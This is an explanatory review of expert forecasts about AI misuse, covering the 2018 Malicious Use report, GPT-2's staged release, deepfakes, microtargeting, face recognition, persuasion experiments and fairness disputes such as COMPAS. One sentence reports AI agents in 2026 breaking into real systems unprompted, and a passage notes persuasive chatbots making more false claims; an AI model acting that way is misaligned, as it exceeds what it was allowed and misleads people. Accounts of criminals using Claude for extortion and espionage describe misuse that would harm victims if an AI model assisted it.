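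In one of the digital scenarios, an administrator called Jackie manages a company's security robot. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains, and she sees an advertisement for a model train sale at a nearby shop. The brochure she requests contains malicious software that steals her password, so whoever buys the password can take over the robot. The manufacturer had guaranteed that the robot was hack-proof, but the criminals get in by deceiving Jackie. AI lets them exploit a hobby that would be too trivial for a human criminal to research.

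In the physical scenario, set in Berlin, an attacker hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make that the finance ministry uses. The robot slips in among the ministry's own machines and cleans normally until it recognises the minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop where the buyer paid cash, and they have no further leads. AI gives the attacker anonymity more than destructive power, since a person could have carried the same bomb but would probably have died or been caught.

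The report forecast that physical attacks would be hard to stop for some years. The Islamic State was already dropping explosives from hobby drones flown by people, and programmers could freely download software for navigation and face detection. Airports and military bases could afford defences such as radar, nets and lasers, but these were too expensive to protect crowded streets. Hardware was easier to control than software, however. One company, DJI, sold about 70% of the world's consumer drones, so a government could achieve a lot by regulating that company alone. Police could also restrict the supply of explosives.

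Brundage told AFP that he was particularly worried about autonomous drones used for terror and about automated cyberattacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Top Experts Warn Against ‘Malicious Use’ of AI*. The drone forecast was less well supported, since he and his co-authors had noted that much of robotics had changed far less than image recognition had.

### The recommendations

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations:

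1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. AI researchers should consider how people might misuse their work, and let this influence what they study and publish.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

The report's recommendations are mostly about who should talk to whom. The authors said they did not want to make very specific proposals that might prove unworkable. They were more concrete about computer security, where they wanted AI developers to copy "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its faults before an enemy does. They also suggested a way for people to report faults in AI systems privately, so developers could fix them before anyone published the details.

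The report's most controversial idea was to rethink openness in research. Machine learning researchers usually published their results freely, often with the code. The report raised the question of whether some findings should be published late, in part or not at all. It described openness as a range, from a vague account of an achievement to the trained system with its code and instructions. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to copy the result.

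They suggested three ways to limit sharing:

- Pre-publication risk assessment: researchers consider possible misuse before deciding what to publish.
- Central access: users send requests to a system that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can limit or refuse them.
- Selective sharing: researchers give sensitive results only to organisations they trust.

Less sharing slows down honest researchers as well as criminals, and central access gives more power to the companies that provide it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. It also said that secrecy was unlikely to work completely, since well-funded attackers could steal code. Its argument for restriction was that less capable attackers might have to wait or give up.

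### GPT-2 as a test of openness

OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice a year later. On 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Fearing misuse, the company released only a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Three of the Malicious Use report's authors, Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Brundage, worked at OpenAI by then.

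The company then moved to a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while it watched for misuse. Model size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8% of the full model's size. The company released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, outside research partners studied the larger versions.

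Critics objected to both the decision and the way OpenAI made it. Some compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made fake pictures easy without destroying public trust. A defender of the company replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The same magazine printed the opposite view in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. A writer for the teaching group fast.ai made a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen rightly.

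The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a different complaint, although its own staff had helped write the Malicious Use report. It took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought OpenAI had handled the announcement badly, because hinting at dangers without good evidence carries its own risks. OpenAI had also withheld the training code and the full dataset, which made its claims harder for others to check.

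*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the company had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" by the time it published the full model. That can't settle the argument, because misuse may have been rare thanks to OpenAI's caution, or because the model wasn't good enough to be worth misusing, or most of it may have gone unseen. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which suggests that the delay could not have lasted much longer.

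Some developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted that the company Hugging Face had decided not to release a large conversational version of GPT-2, and that the researchers behind a similar model, GROVER, had at first withheld their largest versions. But a staged release only works if nobody leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, the trained numbers needed to run it. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

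### What researchers thought of pre-publication review

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They asked whether companies, universities and governments that do machine learning research should practise "pre-publication review". Fifty-nine percent agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

The question described a modest commitment. For work that might cause harm, the lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing it, and the discussion would have to be capable of changing a real decision, such as whether to leave something out. Respondents were told to consider how much of researchers' time this would take. They could answer "I don't know" but had no neutral option, which may have pushed some undecided people into "somewhat agree". The result shows support for serious discussion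 before publishing, but is much weaker evidence of support for withholding results.

The same researchers strongly favoured openness in other answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 84% thought a high-level description of the methods must always be shared. Only 22% said the same of the trained model, the part OpenAI had held back. These views are compatible because a researcher can publish an idea in full without releasing the finished tool. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers about sharing, so the support for openness did not come only from people with no product to protect.

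Support for review was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety research or wanted it to have a higher priority. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two conferences from which the survey drew respondents, began requiring a statement of each paper's possible impact. It also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting advisers. But this kind of review comes late, since many researchers post their papers online before a conference accepts them.

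### "No substantial risks" for five years

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the web security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the authors had exaggerated. He told Gizmodo that he expected AI to cause no substantial risks or revolutions in the digital world for at least five years. He argued that criminals already used simple machine learning but succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, so AI was merely an "auxiliary accelerator". He added that defenders would use AI too, and that criminal hackers usually couldn't afford the long and expensive investment needed to develop it.

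His first reason held up well over his five-year period, which ended in early 2023. Some of the most damaging attacks in that time involved no known use of AI. In 2021, for example, criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States, after getting in through an old account with a stolen password. An attacker with ordinary tools can break into an organisation that leaves such an account open.

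Fraud was an early exception. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes said that thieves had used software to imitate the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them €220,000. The claim that they used software rests on the insurer's account, but the method closely matches the 2018 forecast. Kolochenko was still broadly right about the scale, since one such theft does not amount to a revolution.

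He was wrong about cost, because criminals did not have to develop AI themselves. Companies spent billions of dollars on general-purpose models and offered them to the public for a small fee or nothing. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeared in November 2022, three months before the five years were up. Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of rapid spread, though they expected criminals to benefit mainly from published research and code.

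### What happened after 2023

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that chatbots might "eventually" pose as another person on video, so this forecast came true, about a year after the five-year period their report covered. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described AI-assisted scams as well documented but found little systematic data on how common or how costly they were.

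Hackers also began to use language models, at first for small tasks. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts used by five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models to look up information, translate documents and correct code. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help beyond what other tools offered. This was close to Kolochenko's description of AI as an accelerator.

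By 2025 AI was giving criminals substantial help. In August the AI company Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal had the software choose which data to take and analyse each victim's finances to work out how much to demand. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues had listed almost the same use of AI, which was to estimate how much victims would be willing to pay.

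In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. The attackers relied mostly on common hacking tools that anyone can download.

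These accounts come from Anthropic, which was describing the misuse of its own product. It could see what the attackers typed, which outsiders couldn't, but it also had an interest in appearing capable and vigilant. Some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its accounts. The cases still support the 2018 argument for central access. Anthropic could spot the attackers and close their accounts because Claude ran on computers it controlled, which it couldn't have done if they had downloaded the model.

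Independent tests support this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Nobody is trying to stop the attack in these tests, so they measure ability better than they predict damage. In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems without an attacker telling them to, which is a different danger from the deliberate misuse that Brundage and colleagues studied.

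| Forecast in 2018 | First well-known case | Result by the February 2023 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices used for fraud | Theft from a British energy company, 2019 | On time, if the insurer was right |
| Impersonation on video calls | Arup in Hong Kong, 2024 | About a year late |
| AI that carries out much of a cyberattack | Extortion and spying campaigns, 2025 | More than two years late |
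| Assassination by a disguised service robot | None known | Has not happened |
| Criminals crashing self-driving cars by fooling their AI | None known | Has not happened |

The more general forecast, that AI would help attackers more than defenders unless people prepared, has not been settled. Security teams use the same models to find and repair faults, as Kolochenko expected. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI in their operations, but that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Brundage and colleagues had expected defence to go better where a solution was visible and companies had a reason to adopt it, and worse where the target was a person. A company can repair a faulty program for all its customers at once, but it has no similar way to stop employees from trusting an imitation of a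 familiar voice.

The forecasts about physical attacks have been the least accurate. Drones have become much more important in war, and armed groups use them too, but the known attacks by terrorists and criminals have mostly depended on human pilots. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a parade, and people appear to have steered them. Autonomy would have added little to such an attack. An autonomous drone would also have been harder to obtain than a chatbot, since an attacker has to buy, arm and test the machine, and each new attack needs another one.

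## What did experts fear from manipulation and surveillance?

Brundage and colleagues also applied their argument about cheaper attacks to politics. They and many other experts feared that AI would make it cheap to forge video and text, to aim propaganda at individual voters and to watch whole populations. Surveillance has since spread much as they expected. Forged videos have so far harmed individual women more than elections. AI has become very persuasive, but mainly because it supplies a lot of information quickly. Tailoring messages to a voter's personality seems to add little.

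### Forged video and text

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which machine learning imitates a real person. The face-swapping programs that appeared in late 2017 learned from many pictures of two people. They reduced each picture to a short code for the pose and expression, and learned to redraw either person's face from that code. To make a forgery, the user supplied a video of one person, and the program drew the other's face with the same expressions. Film studios could already do something similar with skilled artists, so AI mostly saved the artists' labour.

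In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues imagined realistic fake videos of heads of state making inflammatory remarks. People usually accepted a good recording as proof of what had happened, and investigators had used footage to document war crimes in Syria. Brundage and colleagues thought that in 2018 it was still easier to authenticate a video than to forge one convincingly, but that this might not last. They also expected software to write fake news stories, as it already wrote routine sports and financial reports. A propagandist could then post so much false or distracting material that readers would struggle to find anything reliable, even if nobody believed any particular post. They thought authoritarian governments would benefit from the general distrust.

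In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) expected deepfake technology to spread quickly to people with no special skill. They also expected forgeries to help people who had really done what a video showed, because the public would know that any recording might be fake. They called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Two early political cases fit this idea better than they fit the fear of forged speeches. Rappler (2019) reported that the head of Deeptrace, a company that researched deepfake detection, cited events in Gabon and Malaysia as signs that deepfakes were already destabilising politics. In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo suspected that a New Year video of him after a long illness was fake, and some soldiers attempted a coup a week later. In Malaysia, a minister's defenders suggested that a compromising video was a forgery. Nobody has shown that either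 video was fake, so doubt alone may have done the damage.

Most actual deepfakes were pornographic rather than political. Deeptrace (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, 96% were pornographic, and all of the pornographic ones showed women. Four websites devoted to such videos had over 134 million views. The lead author, Henry Ajder, told Fortune (2019) that most deepfakes were not yet good enough to fool most people. That made them somewhat less worrying for elections, but a pornographic deepfake can humiliate the woman it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake.

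California's legislators responded to both dangers in October 2019. Tech Brew (2019) reported that one new law let people sue anyone who made pornographic deepfakes of them without consent, and another banned deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election.

### Propaganda aimed at individual voters

Political microtargeting means using personal data to choose which message each voter sees. The case usually cited was Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people took it, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect data on users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan had obtained data on up to 87 million people.

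The quiz answers were valuable because a model could compare them with the pages each person had "liked" on Facebook, learn which likes went with which traits, and then estimate the personality of people who had never taken the quiz. A campaign could then show anxious voters a frightening advertisement about crime and sociable voters a friendlier one. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel had used likes to predict personal traits in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013). Given the likes of one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time, but it was much less accurate about personality.

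Canvassers had always adapted what they said to each voter, but each conversation took time. Software could sort millions of voters at almost no extra cost. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to go further and write personalised messages for voters in swing districts, or find influential people online whom a propagandist could then bribe or mislead. They thought the same methods would be even more dangerous if terrorist recruiters used them.

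They also pointed out that a social media company can influence people just by changing which posts they see. In 2014 Facebook revealed that it had adjusted the news feeds of over half a million users to see whether this changed the emotional tone of their own posts, and that the effect was small.

### The evidence that microtargeting was weak

Many political scientists doubted that Cambridge Analytica had changed any result. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose. They found exceptions, including when a campaign put unusual effort into identifying persuadable voters and its opponent held unusually unpopular positions. Identifying persuadable voters is a form of targeting, so the study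 does not show that targeting never works.

The best evidence on the other side came from advertisements for cosmetics and games. Matz and colleagues reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) that matching Facebook advertisements to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatching them. Other researchers replied that Facebook's software had selected who saw each advertisement, so the groups might have differed in other ways. Changing someone's vote is also harder than selling them cosmetics, because most voters already have a firm preference.

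Later studies mostly supported the sceptics. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people for *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). On average an advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect varied little between kinds of people. This weakens the case for microtargeting, which can only help if people respond differently to the same message.

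Tappin and colleagues did find a benefit in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). In one of their studies, choosing the best advertisement for each person was at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, though mainly on one of two issues. Using more than one fact about each person added no further benefit, so a campaign that knows a voter's age or party may gain little from a psychological profile.

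The UK's Information Commissioner, who regulates the use of personal data, investigated Cambridge Analytica and reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used familiar methods and common software. Some Cambridge Analytica staff had themselves doubted the company's claims. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), a survey of AI's social effects from a research institute at New York University, had carefully described the company as "seeking to manipulate" elections. The evidence makes it unlikely that personality targeting decided the 2016 votes. But it is little help in judging the more distant danger of a machine that could argue with each voter, because nobody had built one to test.

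### Cameras that recognise people

Face recognition starts with a picture, perhaps from a street camera or a driving licence. Software finds the face, turns it into a list of numbers and compares the list with others in a database. If two lists are similar enough to meet a threshold set by the operator, the program reports a match. With a lower threshold, it finds more wanted people but also flags more strangers who look like them.

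One trained program can check far more camera feeds than a human guard can, for much less than the wages of the analysts it replaces. Brundage and colleagues thought this would matter most to authoritarian governments, many of which already collected data on most citizens but couldn't afford to use it all. AI could pick out the few minutes of video worth watching, or map who talked to whom to identify the leaders of an opposition movement.

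The most extreme example was Xinjiang, in western China. Whittaker and colleagues described how the authorities there gathered data on the Uighur minority from cameras, checkpoints, spyware and devices that detect nearby phones. Machine learning tools combined the data to produce lists of people to detain in re-education camps, which were then estimated to hold between several hundred thousand and nearly a million people. Whittaker and colleagues warned against seeing this as a purely Chinese problem. In the United States, immigration officers were using Palantir software to combine public records with data bought from brokers and build profiles of people to deport.

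American police had also begun to use face recognition. Amazon sold a sheriff's department in Oregon a service called Rekognition, which could compare faces with at least 300,000 arrest photos. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, tested it by comparing photos of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the test cost $12.33.

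Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Whittaker and colleagues mistakenly gave the 40% as the error rate for non-white members. The real rate was about one in ten, compared with about one in 25 for white members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold, which was lower than the one Amazon recommended to police. This is a fair point about the number of errors, but police could also use the default.

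Some companies claimed their software could read emotions from faces, a technique researchers call affect recognition. Whittaker and colleagues rejected the science behind this technique. The software relied on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions look the same on everyone's face, but other psychologists had found that expressions depend heavily on culture and situation. A university in Minnesota had nevertheless considered using such a program to tell teachers how their students felt.

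Predictions about individuals could also go badly wrong. In a scenario in the Malicious Use report, a "predictive civil disruption system" flags a man called Avinash after he writes angry posts about corruption and buys smoke bombs for a protest. The policeman who comes for him says that nobody can argue with 99.9% accuracy. But if such a system watches ten million people, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and judges 99.9% of each group correctly, it will flag 999 of the plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so about ten out of every eleven people it flags will be innocent.

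### Privacy and control

Losing one's privacy can be a harm in itself. If a man secretly films his neighbour's bedroom, he wrongs her even if he never shows anyone the film. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica likewise wronged millions of Facebook users by taking their data without permission, and the weak evidence that microtargeting changes votes does not excuse this. The loss is harder to repair with face data, because people can't change their face as they can a password.

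Surveillance is also a means of control, and this was experts' greater fear about governments. Snow worried that face recognition would discourage people from protesting or practising their religion. Someone who believes that the cameras at a demonstration will identify her may stay at home, even if nobody looks at the pictures and the police arrest no one.

More accurate face recognition would protect innocent people from wrongful arrest, but it would also help a government find its critics. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founders of the AI Now Institute, therefore called face recognition systems "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work" in the institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). Asking for consent would not solve this problem, since a government that wants to control people can make them register their faces.

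Crawford and Whittaker also described how surveillance spread without a public decision. The FBI and immigration officers had searched millions of driving licence photos without approval from state or federal lawmakers. Over 400 police departments had partnerships with Amazon, under which they encouraged residents to buy the company's Ring doorbell cameras and gained access to a portal of the cameras' videos. Passers-by had no say in whether homeowners bought cameras that could film them.

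San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and two more cities soon followed. The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* urged regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions such as hiring and insurance. Whittaker told the House Oversight Committee in written testimony that technical standards would not be enough, because vendors could pass a narrow test and call their product safe regardless of how customers used it. She wanted governments and companies to stop using face recognition in sensitive settings. Police forces replied that the technology helped them find violent criminals and missing children. Brundage and colleagues accepted that surveillance tools could catch terrorists as well as oppress ordinary citizens, so they called for a public debate about acceptable uses.

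### How persuasive AI has become

In 2018, experts had little direct evidence for their fear of persuasive AI, because no program could yet hold a convincing political argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In their main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

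The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
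|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They still lost, and their small improvement could have been due to chance. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. This let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were wrong.

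Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point shift in opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to take a paid survey, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a company that builds a popular chatbot already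 has an audience.

These results support the 2018 warning about automated persuasion but not its emphasis on personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Giving the AI personal information about its listener made it only slightly more persuasive, while training it to persuade helped much more. It also made more false claims when it was more persuasive. A privacy law that stopped campaigns from profiling voters would therefore do little to make such a chatbot less persuasive.

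### AI-made content in elections

Forged recordings of politicians have appeared in several countries. In March 2022 hackers published a crude fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, but few people believed it. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but it is impossible to say whether the recording was the reason. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

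Researchers who looked for wider effects in 2024 found little. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research, found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no evidence that they changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. However, such counts only include material that somebody noticed, so they leave out what chatbots told voters in private. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert propagandists now use AI for two-way conversations.

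Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found some evidence for the liar's dividend in experiments on over 15,000 Americans (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2025). Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. So people still tended to trust video at the time of these experiments.

Sexual deepfakes have become a much larger problem. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In 2019 Deeptrace had found fewer than 15,000 deepfake videos of all kinds. The two figures measure different things, but they give an idea of how easy the forgeries have become to make. A 2025 US law requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid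 complaint.

### Face recognition since 2019

A case from Moscow shows what experts meant by control. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

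In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues compared records of local unrest in China with government purchases of face recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after protests, and those that did had less unrest later. Other police measures may explain part of this, but the result is consistent with surveillance suppressing dissent.

Police use has grown in democracies too. London's Metropolitan Police scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests with the help of live cameras. It reported only ten false alerts, eight of them about black people. Errors were much rarer than in the ACLU's test, but greater accuracy doesn't address the objection to having to pass through a police check on the way to the shops. In the US, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and several similar cases have followed.

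The company Clearview AI has copied billions of photos from websites and social media so that police can search for almost anyone. Regulators in several European countries have fined it for this, but it has continued to operate.

Governments have regulated face recognition unevenly. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police in the EU may use live face recognition in public only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime. In June 2025 China introduced rules that stop businesses from making face recognition the only way to prove identity when there are alternatives, but the rules do little to restrict the security services. In the United States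 some cities and states restrict police use, though a few have relaxed their bans. In 2025 US immigration officers began using a phone app that can identify a person from a photo taken in the street.

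## What harm did experts expect without ill intent?

In 2018 and 2019 many experts expected AI to treat people unfairly, cause accidents and put people out of work, even when nobody intended harm. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave high ratings to bias in criminal justice, vehicle safety and the failure of critical systems. By then researchers had measured bias in products already on sale, and a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. Mass unemployment has not arrived, though by 2026 there were signs of trouble for young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

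### How biased data produces biased decisions

A machine learning program copies the patterns in its examples, including unfair ones. Amazon trained a program on past job applications to score new ones, and it favored men. According to Responsible Science (2019), the magazine of a British campaign group, the program gave lower scores to applications containing words such as "women's".

Suppose a company that has mostly hired men trains a program to predict its hiring decisions. In the company's records, applicants who listed "captain of the women's chess club" were rejected more often than they were offered a job, so the program will mark the phrase down. Deleting the applicant's sex from the form doesn't solve the problem, because the program can infer it from hobbies, schools and choice of words. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had dismissed fears of superintelligence, told the BBC that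 the biggest danger was that "we use these tools to entrench our existing biases".

A program can also be unfair because its examples leave people out, as when it learns about faces mainly from pictures of white men. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two collections of photos that researchers used to test face software. People with lighter skin made up 80% of one and 86% of the other, so a program could fail badly on darker faces and still score well overall.

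### The *Gender Shades* study

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The software had to label each face male or female, which is simpler than identifying a person.

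| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software was 94% accurate overall, but it misjudged one darker-skinned woman in five. Looking at sex or skin colour alone would also have hidden much of the problem. Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men and fairly well on lighter-skinned women, but it misjudged more than a third of darker-skinned women.

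Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photos explained the gap, since some of the African parliaments' pictures were of lower quality. They looked separately at South Africa, whose photos were good and whose members had a wide range of skin colours, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They could not prove that unbalanced training data caused the gap, because the companies did not disclose what data they had used.

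The companies reduced these errors once someone had pointed them out. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to about 2% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. The rate was 31% at Amazon, which the original study had not tested. This suggests that publicity helped more than any general improvement in the technology.

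### The dispute over COMPAS

More accurate software would not have settled the argument about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used its scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores given to defendants in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had been arrested again within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk.

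ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS program was biased against black people. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica quotes the company as calling the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also criticized ProPublica's report in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

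Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake changed the predictive values that Northpointe relied on but had little effect on the error rates behind the charge of bias.

### Why two kinds of fairness can conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers because they measured different things. Northpointe wanted a given rating to mean the same risk for everyone. ProPublica wanted people who would not reoffend to have the same chance of a wrong rating, whatever their race. These standards conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group reoffends.

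In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, compared with 30 of the 100 in group B. A program rates each person high or low risk, and its ratings are equally reliable for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
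| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A high rating means a 60% risk in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard. But a person in group A who will stay out of trouble is about four times as likely to get a high rating as someone in group B who will too.

The programmers could try to equalise the errors by moving about three-quarters of group A's high-risk people to low risk. The program can't distinguish the future reoffenders among them from the rest, so it would move both. Nearly half of the "low-risk" people in group A would then reoffend, compared with a fifth in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same rating differently in each group.

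Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. Suppose the scores are probabilities and are reliable within each group. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of its non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of its reoffenders. Reliable scores must average out to the share who reoffend, so

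*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*

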